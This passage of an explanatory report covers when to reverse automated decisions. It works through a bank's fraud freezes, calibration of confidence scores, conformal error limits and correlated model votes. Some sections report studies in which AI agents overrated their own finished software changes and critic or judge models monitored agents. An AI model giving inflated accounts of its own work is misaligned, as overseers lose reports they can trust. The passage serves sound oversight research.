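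### Imperfect checks and partial remedies

Real checks make mistakes. A customer may forge a payslip, and an honest customer may fail to send one. Suppose that a check finds 90% of wrong freezes (its sensitivity, Se) and clears 95% of right ones (its specificity, Sp). If the bank follows the result, its expected cost is

r + q[Se × B + (1 − Se) × L] + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)(B + W).

The first bracket covers wrong freezes, which the bank either lifts or misses. The last term covers right freezes that the bank lifts by mistake. Of the 1,280 flagged freezes, the bank would correctly lift 288, miss 32 wrong ones and wrongly lift 48. The cost per case rises from $7.50 to $16, still much less than the $50 cost of leaving the freeze in place. The most the bank should pay for the check falls from $47.50 to $39.

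A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, make this point about tests for tuberculosis. The doctor should skip the test if the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would leave its probability below the treatment threshold, or so likely that even a negative result would leave it above. In the bank's case, suppose a check flags 60% of wrong freezes but also 40% of right ones. A flag would raise q from 25% to 33%, just short of the 34% needed for reversal. The bank would leave the freeze in place whatever the result, so it would gain nothing from running this check.

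de Rooij and colleagues add that a test with a real cost, or one that can itself do harm, may not be worth doing even when its result could change the decision. The bank's 90%/95% check illustrates this. If it were free, it would be worth running at any q between 2.8% and 83%. At $5, the range narrows to between 5.7% and 79%.

The compensating transaction may also be imperfect. Suppose that lifting a wrong freeze prevents only half of the remaining $200 of harm, because the customer has already missed a rent payment and will have to deal with the consequences. If reversal removes a share h of L, its expected cost is

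B + (1 − q)W + q(1 − h)L,

and it beats leaving when

q > (B + W)/(hL + W).

When h is one half, the threshold rises from 34% to 100/190, or 53%. A check is also worth less, because finding a wrong freeze saves less. The most the bank should pay for a perfect check on a flagged freeze drops from $47.50 to $22.50. If the remedy removed less than 5% of the harm, it would be worth less than the $10 it costs.

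Anyone who bases the reversal threshold on the full harm of a mistake will therefore reverse too readily when the remedy is weak. An apology for a disclosed diagnosis is an extreme case, because L is very large but h is close to zero.

### A test on simulated robots

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AquaMend*, a paper from September 2026, derive almost the same rule for robots. Their simulated robot pours water into cups, relying on earlier measurements of how full each cup is. If someone adds water after the measurement, the robot may carry out its plan perfectly and still pour into the wrong cup. When an alarm suggests that one of the robot's beliefs is out of date, the robot can carry on, undo the actions that relied on the belief, or measure again. In the notation used here, the costs are

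- keep: qL
- rollback: B
- re-probe: r + q × min(B, L)

and the robot chooses the lowest. If safety rules forbid it to ignore the alarm, keeping is off the table. If correction would mean undoing something irreversible, such as a pour that it can't take back, it has to pass the problem on.

These formulas omit W. Liu and colleagues deliberately add no extra penalty for undoing a correct action, which is reasonable for their robot because B already includes the time spent undoing and redoing the work. If a bank used the same formulas, its reversal threshold would be B/L, or 5%, and lifting a flagged freeze would appear to cost $10 instead of $77.50. Checking first would appear to cost $10.50 if the check itself cost $8. The bank would then lift all 1,280 flagged freezes to save an apparent 50 cents on each, and reopen 960 accounts to fraud.

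Liu and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal under three assumptions. First, possible faults are independent, so checking one belief gives no information about another, and the decisions don't share a limited budget. Second, recovery costs add up without overlap, and a rollback removes the whole failure. Third, a check always reveals the truth and changes nothing else.

A bank would often violate the first assumption. If its model misreads salary payments from one large employer, one payslip from that employer is evidence about hundreds of freezes. If the bank's reviewers can handle only 500 checks a week, checking one account also takes time from another. The bank should then start with the checks that save the most per hour of work, and may have to leave some freezes in place that it would otherwise have checked.

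When the assumptions fail, AquaMend plans one check at a time. It compares the expected loss from deciding now with the cost of each possible check plus the expected loss after seeing the result. It carries out the most valuable check, updates its probabilities and repeats this until no check is worth its cost. Troubleshooting programs have long worked in a similar way, as *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes.

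The main experiment used this step-by-step method because the pouring task violates the independence assumption, so its results don't directly test the three formulas. The experiment had 32 scenarios, eight each with swapped cups, added water, a faulty sensor and a false alarm. Liu and colleagues measured losses in simulated seconds and converted uncorrected errors into the same unit.

| Method | Full recoveries out of 32 | Average loss |
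|---|---|---|
| AquaMend | 28 | 71.4 |
| Decision-theoretic troubleshooting | 25 | 72.1 |
| No additional measurements | 21 | 84.3 |
| Full restart | 24 | 91.0 |

AquaMend's average loss was 21.6% lower than that of a full restart, a statistically significant difference. It was also lower than that of the older troubleshooting method, which Liu and colleagues take from Breese and Heckerman, but not significantly (p = 0.465). These two totals were similar because AquaMend lost much less by undoing actions (2.8 against 14.4) but more through errors it left uncorrected (14.4 against 9.7) and through continuing the task.

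The evidence that checking helps is mixed. The average loss was higher without additional measurements, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In an earlier, simpler simulation with 6,100 episodes, removing the measurements cut the success rate from 90% to 21%. Making the measurements noisier cut the rate to 73%, which supports the point about imperfect checks. Liu and colleagues built all of these simulations themselves and have not tried the method on a physical robot.

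Planning one check at a time can also mean stopping too soon. In another of their tests, exactly one of six beliefs was wrong, and no single measurement was worth making on its own, although the full series was. AquaMend measured nothing and incurred a loss of 4.0, while a program that planned the whole series reduced the expected loss to 3.75. An operator with many suspect actions could make the same mistake by rejecting each check individually.

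### Waiting before deciding

An operator can also postpone the decision, which is easiest before the action has taken effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps some of an AI agent's actions pending until the task they belong to is ready to commit. If the agent is booking a holiday, the software makes the refundable reservations at once but holds the confirmation email, which it discards if the flight booking fails. In one test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

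A pending state keeps B low because nobody outside has acted on the result. A pending payment can be cancelled with one command, but once the money is in a stranger's account, it may be impossible to recover. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) uses the term "premature externalization" for releasing an effect that may later need to be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for a trip that the system later cancels.

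Holding an action gives the operator time, but doesn't by itself show whether the action was right. Atomix does not evaluate the agent's decisions, although an operator can attach a check that runs just before release. It may also be unclear whether an action happened at all. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that databases have procedures for settling an uncertain outcome among themselves, but an outside service may offer no way to find out whether it carried out a command. In that case, waiting longer helps only if someone can find out another way.

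Delay can also harm people whose actions were fine. UK law now allows a bank to hold certain payments for up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains. The government's draft, *The Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), allowed the delay only for contacting the payer or other relevant people, and only for as long as that required. The RPC, which officially reviewed the plan's impact assessment, noted in *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024) that delays could slow legitimate payments and might hit small businesses disproportionately.

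An action already in force stays in place during a check, so a wrong one keeps doing harm until the check is finished. Suppose the bank's freezes expire after ten days and a wrong one does $20 of harm a day, for the total of $200 in the example. If the payslip takes three days to arrive, the delay adds 0.25 × $60 = $15 to the cost of checking a flagged freeze. This brings the cost of checking to $22.50, which is still less than the cost of leaving the freeze in place.

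If the bank has done nothing after five days, only $100 of harm is left to prevent. The reversal threshold rises to 53%, as it did when the remedy removed half the harm. A slow bank therefore needs stronger evidence to justify lifting a freeze, even though the customer has suffered more. Counting only the harm that a reversal can still prevent rewards the bank for being slow, which is a good argument for a deadline.

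Delay also gives other people time to act on the freeze. For example, a lender who learns of it might turn down the customer's mortgage application. The bank then has to write to the lender as well as lift the freeze, so B rises, and the bank can undo a smaller share of the harm.

Another option is to reverse the action provisionally and check afterwards. US law on electronic payments, as published by FindLaw, allows a bank that learns of an alleged error to credit the disputed amount to the customer within ten business days and then take up to 45 days to investigate, while the customer has full use of the money. This moves the cost of the delay from the customer to the bank, which may be unable to recover the money if the claim is false and the customer has spent it. For a frozen account, the bank could allow rent and grocery payments while still blocking large transfers. That prevents much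 of L and exposes the bank to only a small part of W.

### When the harms are hard to price

The rule requires dollar values for harms that have no market price. The bank can look up its staff costs, but it has no comparable source for a dollar value of the distress of a customer who can't pay the rent.

Doctors have the same difficulty. de Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Calculations based on expected harms put the threshold at around 2% to 3%, yet most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because physicians regard harm from unnecessary treatment as worse than harm from a disease they failed to treat. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but their intuitive threshold was 52.5%. It isn't clear whether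 the intuition or the calculation is wrong.

A bank's staff may have a similar bias towards leaving a freeze in place, since they would feel responsible for any fraud that happened after they lifted it. They have less excuse for it than a doctor, because the bank imposed the freeze and, if the freeze was wrong, is causing the harm.

Another objection is that the costs fall on different people. In the example, the customer bears most of L, the bank bears B and r, and W may fall on the bank or on the next victim of a fraudster. Suppose the bank counts only its own losses, and a wrong freeze costs it $20 in complaints and lost business. Its reversal threshold is then 100/110, or 91%, and it will pay no more than $2.50 to check a flagged freeze. It therefore leaves all 1,280 in place. This costs the bank $6,400, but the total harm is $64,000, most of it to customers. Even if the bank counts everyone's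 losses, adding them up treats $90 saved by a fraud victim as a fair exchange for $90 lost by an innocent customer, and that customer might not consider it fair.

A partial reply is to use sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain values to see whether the decision changes. For a flagged freeze with a $5 check, checking is the cheapest option whenever L is above $30, whatever W is. People who disagree about whether a wrong freeze does $100 or $10,000 of harm can still agree to ask for the payslip. With a $60 check, the answer depends on whether L is above $250, so their disagreement matters.

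It matters more when no check is available, as the reversal thresholds for B = $10 show.

| | L = $100 | L = $200 | L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = $10 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| W = $90 | 53% | 34% | 9% |
| W = $500 | 85% | 73% | 34% |

At a q of 25%, the bank should reverse in four of these nine cases and leave the freeze in the other five. Each value should also be an average over the right group. L, for example, is the average harm among wrong freezes, so an average over all frozen accounts will be too low if wrong freezes mostly affect people who need the account for their salary. *The threshold model revisited* separately considers cases where probabilities and harms are linked in this way.

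Prices can be avoided altogether if the operator is willing to count outcomes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied a "critic" model that watched AI agents at work and intervened when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Let f be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, a the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Intervention raises the overall success rate when fa > (1 − f)d, or

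f > d/(a + d).

This is the reversal rule with B set to zero, L replaced by rescued tasks and W by spoiled ones. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so it should help only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

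On question-answering tasks, where agents usually succeeded, the same kind of intervention never helped and reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. The critic predicted failure well (AUROC 0.94 overall), but this was not enough to make the intervention help. An operator could run a similar pilot on past reversals, but 50 cases may include only a few of the rarer outcome. Counting rescued and spoiled tasks also involves a value judgement, because it gives them equal weight.

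The operator can instead set a fixed limit on errors. Suppose the bank decides that no more than 50 of the 400 wrongly frozen customers may stay frozen. Perfect checks on the flagged accounts find 320 of the 400 and leave 80, so the bank has to find another 30 among the 8,720 unflagged accounts. If it picks accounts at random, it has to check about 3,270 of them. Checking them and lifting the 30 freezes costs $16,650 and prevents only $6,000 of harm at the original estimate of L.

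By the cost rule, those extra checks are wasteful. They would be worth their cost only if a wrong freeze did at least $555 of harm. The bank can defend the limit by arguing that $200 was too low, or that there is a maximum number of innocent customers it may leave without their money, however much that saves everyone else. The second argument doesn't depend on L, but someone still has to justify the number 50.

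## What a confidence score says about a past decision

A confidence score is often the first evidence an operator has about q, the probability that the action was wrong. If a bank's fraud model gave a freeze a 90% chance of being right, 10% is a sound estimate of q only if the model's scores are well calibrated. To find the wrong freezes among thousands, the bank also needs scores that discriminate well between right and wrong freezes.

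### Where scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model is asked to answer "freeze" or "allow", the probabilities of those two answers usually add up to less than 100% because the model could have written something else. Engineers then have to rescale them to total 100%.

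A typed decision model makes this step unnecessary. It takes a description of a case, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited two such models: Laya, whose weights are public, and Jev, which customers can use only through an online interface.

Even these two models use the word "confidence" differently. If p is the probability of the chosen option and there are k options, Laya's answer confidence is simply p, while Jev's confidence is

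(kp − 1)/(k − 1).

Jev's confidence score equals 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. On a yes/no question, a probability of 75% appears in Jev's output as a confidence of 50%. Anyone reading old logs needs to know which formula the vendor used.

Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, but a company can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage with its answer. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that this is the only practical method for most agents built on such models, because it needs no internal access, repeated runs or training data. A company with enough past decisions known to be right or wrong can instead train a separate scoring model on them.

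None of these methods guarantees that the confidence score matches how often the model is right. Brom points out that models are usually trained first to predict text and then on people's preferences, and that neither stage requires such a match.

The timing of a score also matters. A score produced with the action comes from the model that made the decision and reflects the information it had then, but it is lost if nobody logged it. A score requested later is a new judgement, perhaps from a newer version of the model. It can take account of evidence that has arrived since, such as a payslip, and of the finished action, though seeing the finished action isn't always an advantage.

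### Agents judging finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence estimates made before, during and after a task. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which AI agents fix or extend real software, typically by changing about 100 lines of code across several files. Automatic tests determined whether each attempt succeeded.

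A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read the code but not change or run it. Before the work, it had only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change. In one version of this final review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

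| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

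After doing the work, GPT gave its changes an average 73% chance of being correct, which implies a 27% chance of being wrong (q). In fact, 65% of the changes were wrong. With the bank's costs, reversing a change that a company has already put into use is cheaper than leaving it when q is above 34%. An operator who believed GPT's estimate would therefore leave the average change in place, even though reversing it would be cheaper.

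The scores were also poor at separating good changes from bad ones. After the work, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The sample was small, with only 22 successes for Gemini, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT's 0.58 and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude's 0.55. Both intervals include 0.5, but they don't rule out a moderately useful score.

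All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than after it, but the differences were not statistically significant. The intervals for the earlier estimates were just as wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task. For one task in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. After seeing the finished change, it gave 82%, but the change failed.

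Confidence estimates made during the work fell as it went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters. But the drop was about as large when the work succeeded as when it failed, so falling confidence in a log is weak evidence of a fault. Gemini was a partial exception because its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period.

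Telling the agent to look for bugs made it less likely to approve bad work. In the ordinary review, agents gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success. When agents were told to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line change that loaded a new piece of data. The agent looking for bugs found that another part of the program would drop that data before anyone saw it, and gave the change a 25% chance.

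For GPT, though, the search for bugs lowered the estimates by almost the same amount for good changes (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so GPT was no better at telling them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger for bad changes, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Using another company's model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem either, because in a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's work as well as their own.

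The study covers only software, and all three models now have successors, so its results may not carry over to other models or kinds of decision. They are still a reason to test a score before relying on it.

### Rescaling a score

Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling. In Platt scaling, they take cases with known outcomes and fit a curve that turns the raw score s into a probability of being right:

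1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))).

The numbers a and b are chosen so that the curve fits the observed outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied this method to GPT's ordinary reviews, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, much better than the 0.30 from looking for bugs. They don't say whether they tested the curve on tasks other than those used to fit it, so ECE on new tasks may be higher than 0.01.

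But rescaling leaves the decisions in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The rescaled score therefore separates right decisions from wrong ones little better than score A in the earlier example, which was perfectly calibrated but gave all 100 freezes the same 80%.

How much q varies after rescaling depends on the AUROC. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, model confidence as two bell curves of equal width, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones. If d is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, then

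AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.58 puts the centres only 0.29 standard deviations apart. The next table applies this model to an agent that fails 65% of the time, and assumes perfect calibration.

| AUROC | q for the middle 80% of decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65% for all of them |
| 0.58 | 57% to 73% |
| 0.70 | 42% to 85% |
| 0.90 | 11% to 98% |

At 0.58, almost every decision has a q fairly close to 65%. The operator should therefore reverse nearly all of them if reversal is worthwhile above 34%, and nearly none if it is worthwhile only above 80%. The score hardly helps the operator choose between decisions, because it provides little more than the overall failure rate, which the operator could have found by counting failures. At 0.90, the 34% threshold does separate decisions that should stand from those that the operator should reverse.

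Li and Steyvers note that better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. Discrimination can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a reviewer who is right 70% of the time chooses in each case between their own answer and the AI system's. If the system is right 75% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.55, Li and Steyvers' formula gives a combined accuracy of about 75%. If the system is right only 70% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.85, the combined accuracy is about 81%, because the reviewer can better tell when to overrule it.

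This calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how reliable each score is, and real reviewers may not. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, with help from an AI assistant. Participants still did better when the assistant's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A company that expects to review and reverse decisions might therefore prefer a system that makes slightly more mistakes if those mistakes are easier to find.

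### Where confidence works better

Confidence can be a good guide for short, well-defined decisions. Brom tested Laya and Jev on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. The models had to pick what the person wanted from five options. Across several versions of Laya and one of Jev, in Portuguese and English, AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96.

Jev got 53 of 1,000 Portuguese requests wrong. Reviewing the 100 answers with the lowest confidence would have found 32 of those mistakes, about six times as many as reviewing a random 100. Roughly one in six of the next 100 answers was wrong, and almost no mistakes were left after that. An operator with a score this good can find most of the wrong actions by starting with the lowest scores and working up.

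Jev gave 728 of the Portuguese answers a probability of 1.00, but four of them were wrong. Jev rounds to two decimal places, so you can't tell those four from the other 724 by their scores.

Rescaling confidence scores is useful when they already separate right answers from wrong ones well. One version of Laya was too cautious in English, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.23. Brom corrected it by temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single fitted factor. The ECE fell to 0.02, so the corrected scores closely matched how often the model was right, and an AUROC of 0.88 showed that they also tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

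Results are mixed for agents on longer tasks. Matsnev asked agents to state their confidence at every step, and ran about 100 tasks per test. GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66. With the simplest prompt, its confidence at the last step still predicted success well in a simulated online shop (AUROC 0.86) and a simulated household (0.85). On copies of real websites, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance.

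Some high AUROCs have little to do with the agent's confidence. When Matsnev combined the scores from all steps using their geometric mean, the AUROC in the household test was 0.91 with the simplest prompt. Replacing the agent's scores with random numbers gave 0.92. Failed runs in that test were longer, and the geometric mean of random numbers tends to fall as more are added. The length of a run can be useful evidence of failure, but an operator can read it from the log without asking for any scores.

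These experiments differ in their tasks, models and types of score, so they can't show why confidence ranked decisions well in some and badly in others. An operator has to measure how well confidence ranks its own system's decisions.

### From a score to a fault probability

To turn scores into values of q, the operator needs to audit a random sample of past decisions, group them by the score recorded at the time, and count the wrong ones in each group. Suppose the bank audits 1,000 of its freezes and finds 40 wrong.

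| Recorded score | Freezes audited | Wrong | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| Below 80% | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The bank can now use the last column instead of the score's face value. With its earlier costs, a $5 check is worth making when q is between 2.6% and 95%, so the bank should leave the top group alone and check the other two. If no check is available, it should reverse none of the groups, because q is below the required 34% in all of them.

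These values are estimates. With 24 wrong freezes out of 100, the 95% interval for q in the lowest group runs from about 17% to 33%. Finer groups would separate the freezes better, but each would contain fewer audited cases. Platt scaling avoids this trade-off by fitting one curve to all the cases, but the true relationship may have a different shape.

The mapping can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular group. After temperature scaling, one version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on all Portuguese requests, but 0.31 on those about dates and times. Part of the gap arises because ECE tends to be too high in small samples, as Brom points out. Still, the bank should separately check any group it has reason to worry about, such as customers who have just changed jobs.

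### When the mix of cases changes

The mapping from confidence scores to error rates is reliable only for cases like those that produced it. If the share of wrong freezes rises from 4% to 20%, the odds that a freeze is wrong rise sixfold, from 1:24 to 1:4. If right and wrong freezes each still receive the same spread of scores as before, the odds in every score group also rise sixfold.

| Recorded score | Old q | New q |
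|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1% | 6% |
| 80% to 95% | 4.5% | 22% |
| Below 80% | 24% | 65% |

A bank that kept using the old table would leave the top group unchecked, even though a $5 check would now be worthwhile. If it couldn't check the lowest group, it would leave that group's freezes in place when it should lift them.

The bank can make this correction if it knows the new share of wrong freezes, but a new kind of mistake is harder to allow for. Suppose a large employer changes its payroll provider, and the model is 98% confident that the new salary payments are fraud. Those wrong freezes fall in the top group, where q is 1% in the table. Adjusting the old figures won't reveal them, so the bank needs newly audited cases.

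Brom measured how far calibration carries over from one task to another. Jev's ECE was 0.02 on the Portuguese voice requests, but 0.08 on news headlines, 0.16 on the truthfulness of political claims and 0.17 on the tone of financial tweets. A company that had verified the score on one of these tasks would have learned little about its reliability on the others.

Small changes in the input can also change a decision. Brom searched for typing errors that would change Laya's decisions. For a version trained on Portuguese requests, a single typo was enough to change 27.5% of 200 decisions. Half the decisions that typos changed had originally had a probability of 99.99% or more. Ordinary typos would change fewer decisions, because these were chosen to do damage. Still, the result shows that a very high score on one wording of a case is weak evidence of how the model would treat another wording.

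### Thresholds that limit errors

An operator may not need a separate q for each decision. It can set a confidence threshold, leave the decisions above it in place and have people check the rest. The simplest method is to choose the lowest threshold above which, say, 99% of the audited cases were right.

That method tends to overstate accuracy. It chooses the threshold where the sample just reaches the 99% target, and the true accuracy there is about as likely to be below 99% as above it. Brom tested the method by drawing thousands of random samples from cases with known answers. In 147 of 190 such evaluations, accuracy at the chosen threshold fell below the target in more than 5% of the samples.

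A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and works down. At each threshold, it calculates the probability of a result at least that good if the true accuracy only just equalled the target, and it stops once that probability exceeds 5%. It passed all 190 evaluations, but it leaves more work for people. For Jev in Portuguese with a 99% target, the simple method accepted 848 of every 1,000 decisions and missed the target in 39% of samples, while Learn then Test accepted 338 and missed it in 1.4%.

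It also needs enough audited cases. Even if every case above a threshold is correct, Learn then Test requires 59 such cases to support a target of 95%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A target of 99% requires 299 cases.

Conformal prediction is a related method that uses labelled cases to limit how often a model errs. Suppose the bank has 199 past decisions for which it knows the correct answers, and 20 of those decisions were wrong. It wants at most 5% of all cases to end in a wrong decision by the model that no human reviewed.

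1. The bank gives each wrong decision a number equal to the model's confidence in it, and each right decision a 0.
2. It sorts the 199 numbers and takes the 190th from the bottom. As 179 of them are 0, this is the tenth-highest confidence among the mistakes. Say it is 92%.
3. From then on, the model decides alone only when its confidence is above 92%. A person decides the other cases.

If the next case comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking of 200. Only ten places lie above the threshold, so the chance that the model makes a mistake with more than 92% confidence is at most 10/200, or 5%. This holds even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, and poor scores only mean that people have to decide more cases.

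*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a system that learns from the people who review its cases. Each human ruling corrects the model's predictions and confidence for similar cases. Because the model keeps changing and people rule on a selected set of cases, the method gives past cases different weights when it sets the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on hateful text, unsafe tool use by robots, workplace hazards and driving collisions. For workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on errors, it sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for an earlier method that used conformal prediction without learning. Its error rate stayed below every limit they tried.

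When the earlier method used the model's stated confidence instead of confidence derived from the model's probabilities, the share of workplace cases that needed a human ruling rose by 28 percentage points. The new method needed about the same number of rulings either way, because it corrects the confidence before using it.

The guarantee covers the average error rate over all final decisions, including the ones people make. For an operator considering reversals, the decisions that matter are those the model made alone, which were 78.3% of cases in the workplace test. If all the errors are in that group, an overall limit of 5% allows an error rate of up to 6.4% among them. If people had decided 57.1% of the cases and the model 42.9%, the same limit would allow up to 11.7%. Learn then Test, by contrast, sets its target for the decisions the model makes alone.

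An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If one sixth of the bank's cases involve new customers, the overall rate could be 5% while the rate is 20% for new customers and 2% for everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues assume that human rulings are always correct. This was true in their experiments because they used the correct answers from each data set in place of human reviewers. But a bank's reviewers will sometimes uphold a wrong freeze, and the method would then count that freeze as correct and use it to set later thresholds.

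They also assume that cases arrive independently from an unchanging source. That assumption would fail if fraudsters changed their tactics, but a much smaller change can also break it. Brom set thresholds using one part of the voice-request collection and tested them on another. One version of Laya was one percentage point less accurate on the second part, and for that version Learn then Test missed its 99% target in 30% of samples.

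Language had a similar effect. Brom set a threshold for Jev in English, aiming for 95% accuracy, and applied it to 51 other languages and regional variants. The threshold reliably met the target in only eight of them, even though Jev's ECE never exceeded 0.03. Accuracy above the threshold was 96.2% in English, so a drop of just over 1.2 points was enough to miss the target. An operator that audits only its English-language decisions therefore can't assume the same threshold will be safe for customers who use other languages.

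A guarantee can also hold without being very useful. Brom used conformal prediction on political claims with six possible truthfulness ratings, producing sets of ratings that should include the correct one 90% of the time. The sets included it in 89% to 91% of cases, but contained about four of the six ratings on average. A reviewer checking whether an earlier rating was wrong would often find both that rating and several alternatives in the set.

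## What agreement among several models says

If a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a freeze was wrong, the bank can run the same case through other models. q should fall if they would all have frozen the account too, and rise if none of them would have. The size of the change depends on where the extra answers come from and how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Repeated runs, fresh answers and judges

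The cheapest method, known as self-consistency, is to run one model several times on the same case and take the most common answer. This exposes errors that come from chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently next time. It can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has a 70% chance of calling a legitimate salary payment fraud, a majority of five runs will call it fraud 84% of the time, and a majority of fifteen runs 95% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that this kind of error can't be detected from how the votes split. A model that is wrong 70% of the time on a case produces any given split, such as four to one, exactly as often as a model that is right 70% of the time.

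The bank can instead give the case to different models without telling them what the first one decided. This can expose mistakes that only one model makes, such as those caused by a gap in its training. But it can't expose a mistake if all the models share its cause. If the bank's records have merged two customers with the same name, every model that reads those records will get the wrong person's history.

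A judge model takes the original decision, often with the reasons for it, and assesses whether it was right. It can catch slips that are visible in the work, such as a wrong sum or a return accepted after the deadline, without redoing the whole task. But it may approve a wrong decision because it looks plausible, as Kaddour and colleagues suspected their reviewing agents did. A judge built on the same model as the original may also make the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a model scored twelve of its own answers to each question in seven tests. Picking the answer with the highest score was less accurate than picking the most common answer on five of the tests, and made almost no difference on the other two.

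### How a shared cause weakens a vote

The case for asking several models goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

Take five models that are each wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong

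0.0003/(0.0003 + 0.328) ≈ 0.1%

of the time.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause that misleads all five, such as a merged customer record. This happens in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each model errs independently one time in nine, which keeps its overall error rate at 20%. The chance that all five are wrong is now just over 10%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.9 × (8/9)⁵, or 50%. A unanimous verdict is wrong

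0.100/(0.100 + 0.499) ≈ 17%

of the time. Unanimity has also become more common, rising from 33% of cases to 60%, so the bank would see more agreement and have less reason to trust it. More models wouldn't solve the problem, because the shared cause would mislead them too.

The effect is strongest in the cases that matter for reversal, where the bank's own model was wrong. A second model would repeat the mistake 56% of the time with the shared cause, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

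Error correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. For two models with the same error rate ε, it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − ε²)/(ε(1 − ε)),

which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the models are always wrong together. In the example with the shared cause, both of any two models are wrong in 11.1% of cases, so ρ is (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.44.

Correlation reduces the number of votes that a panel is really worth. If each error counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the average of n independent votes has a variance of ε(1 − ε)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel is therefore as variable as a smaller panel of independent models, whose size is the effective number of votes:

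n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Models asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
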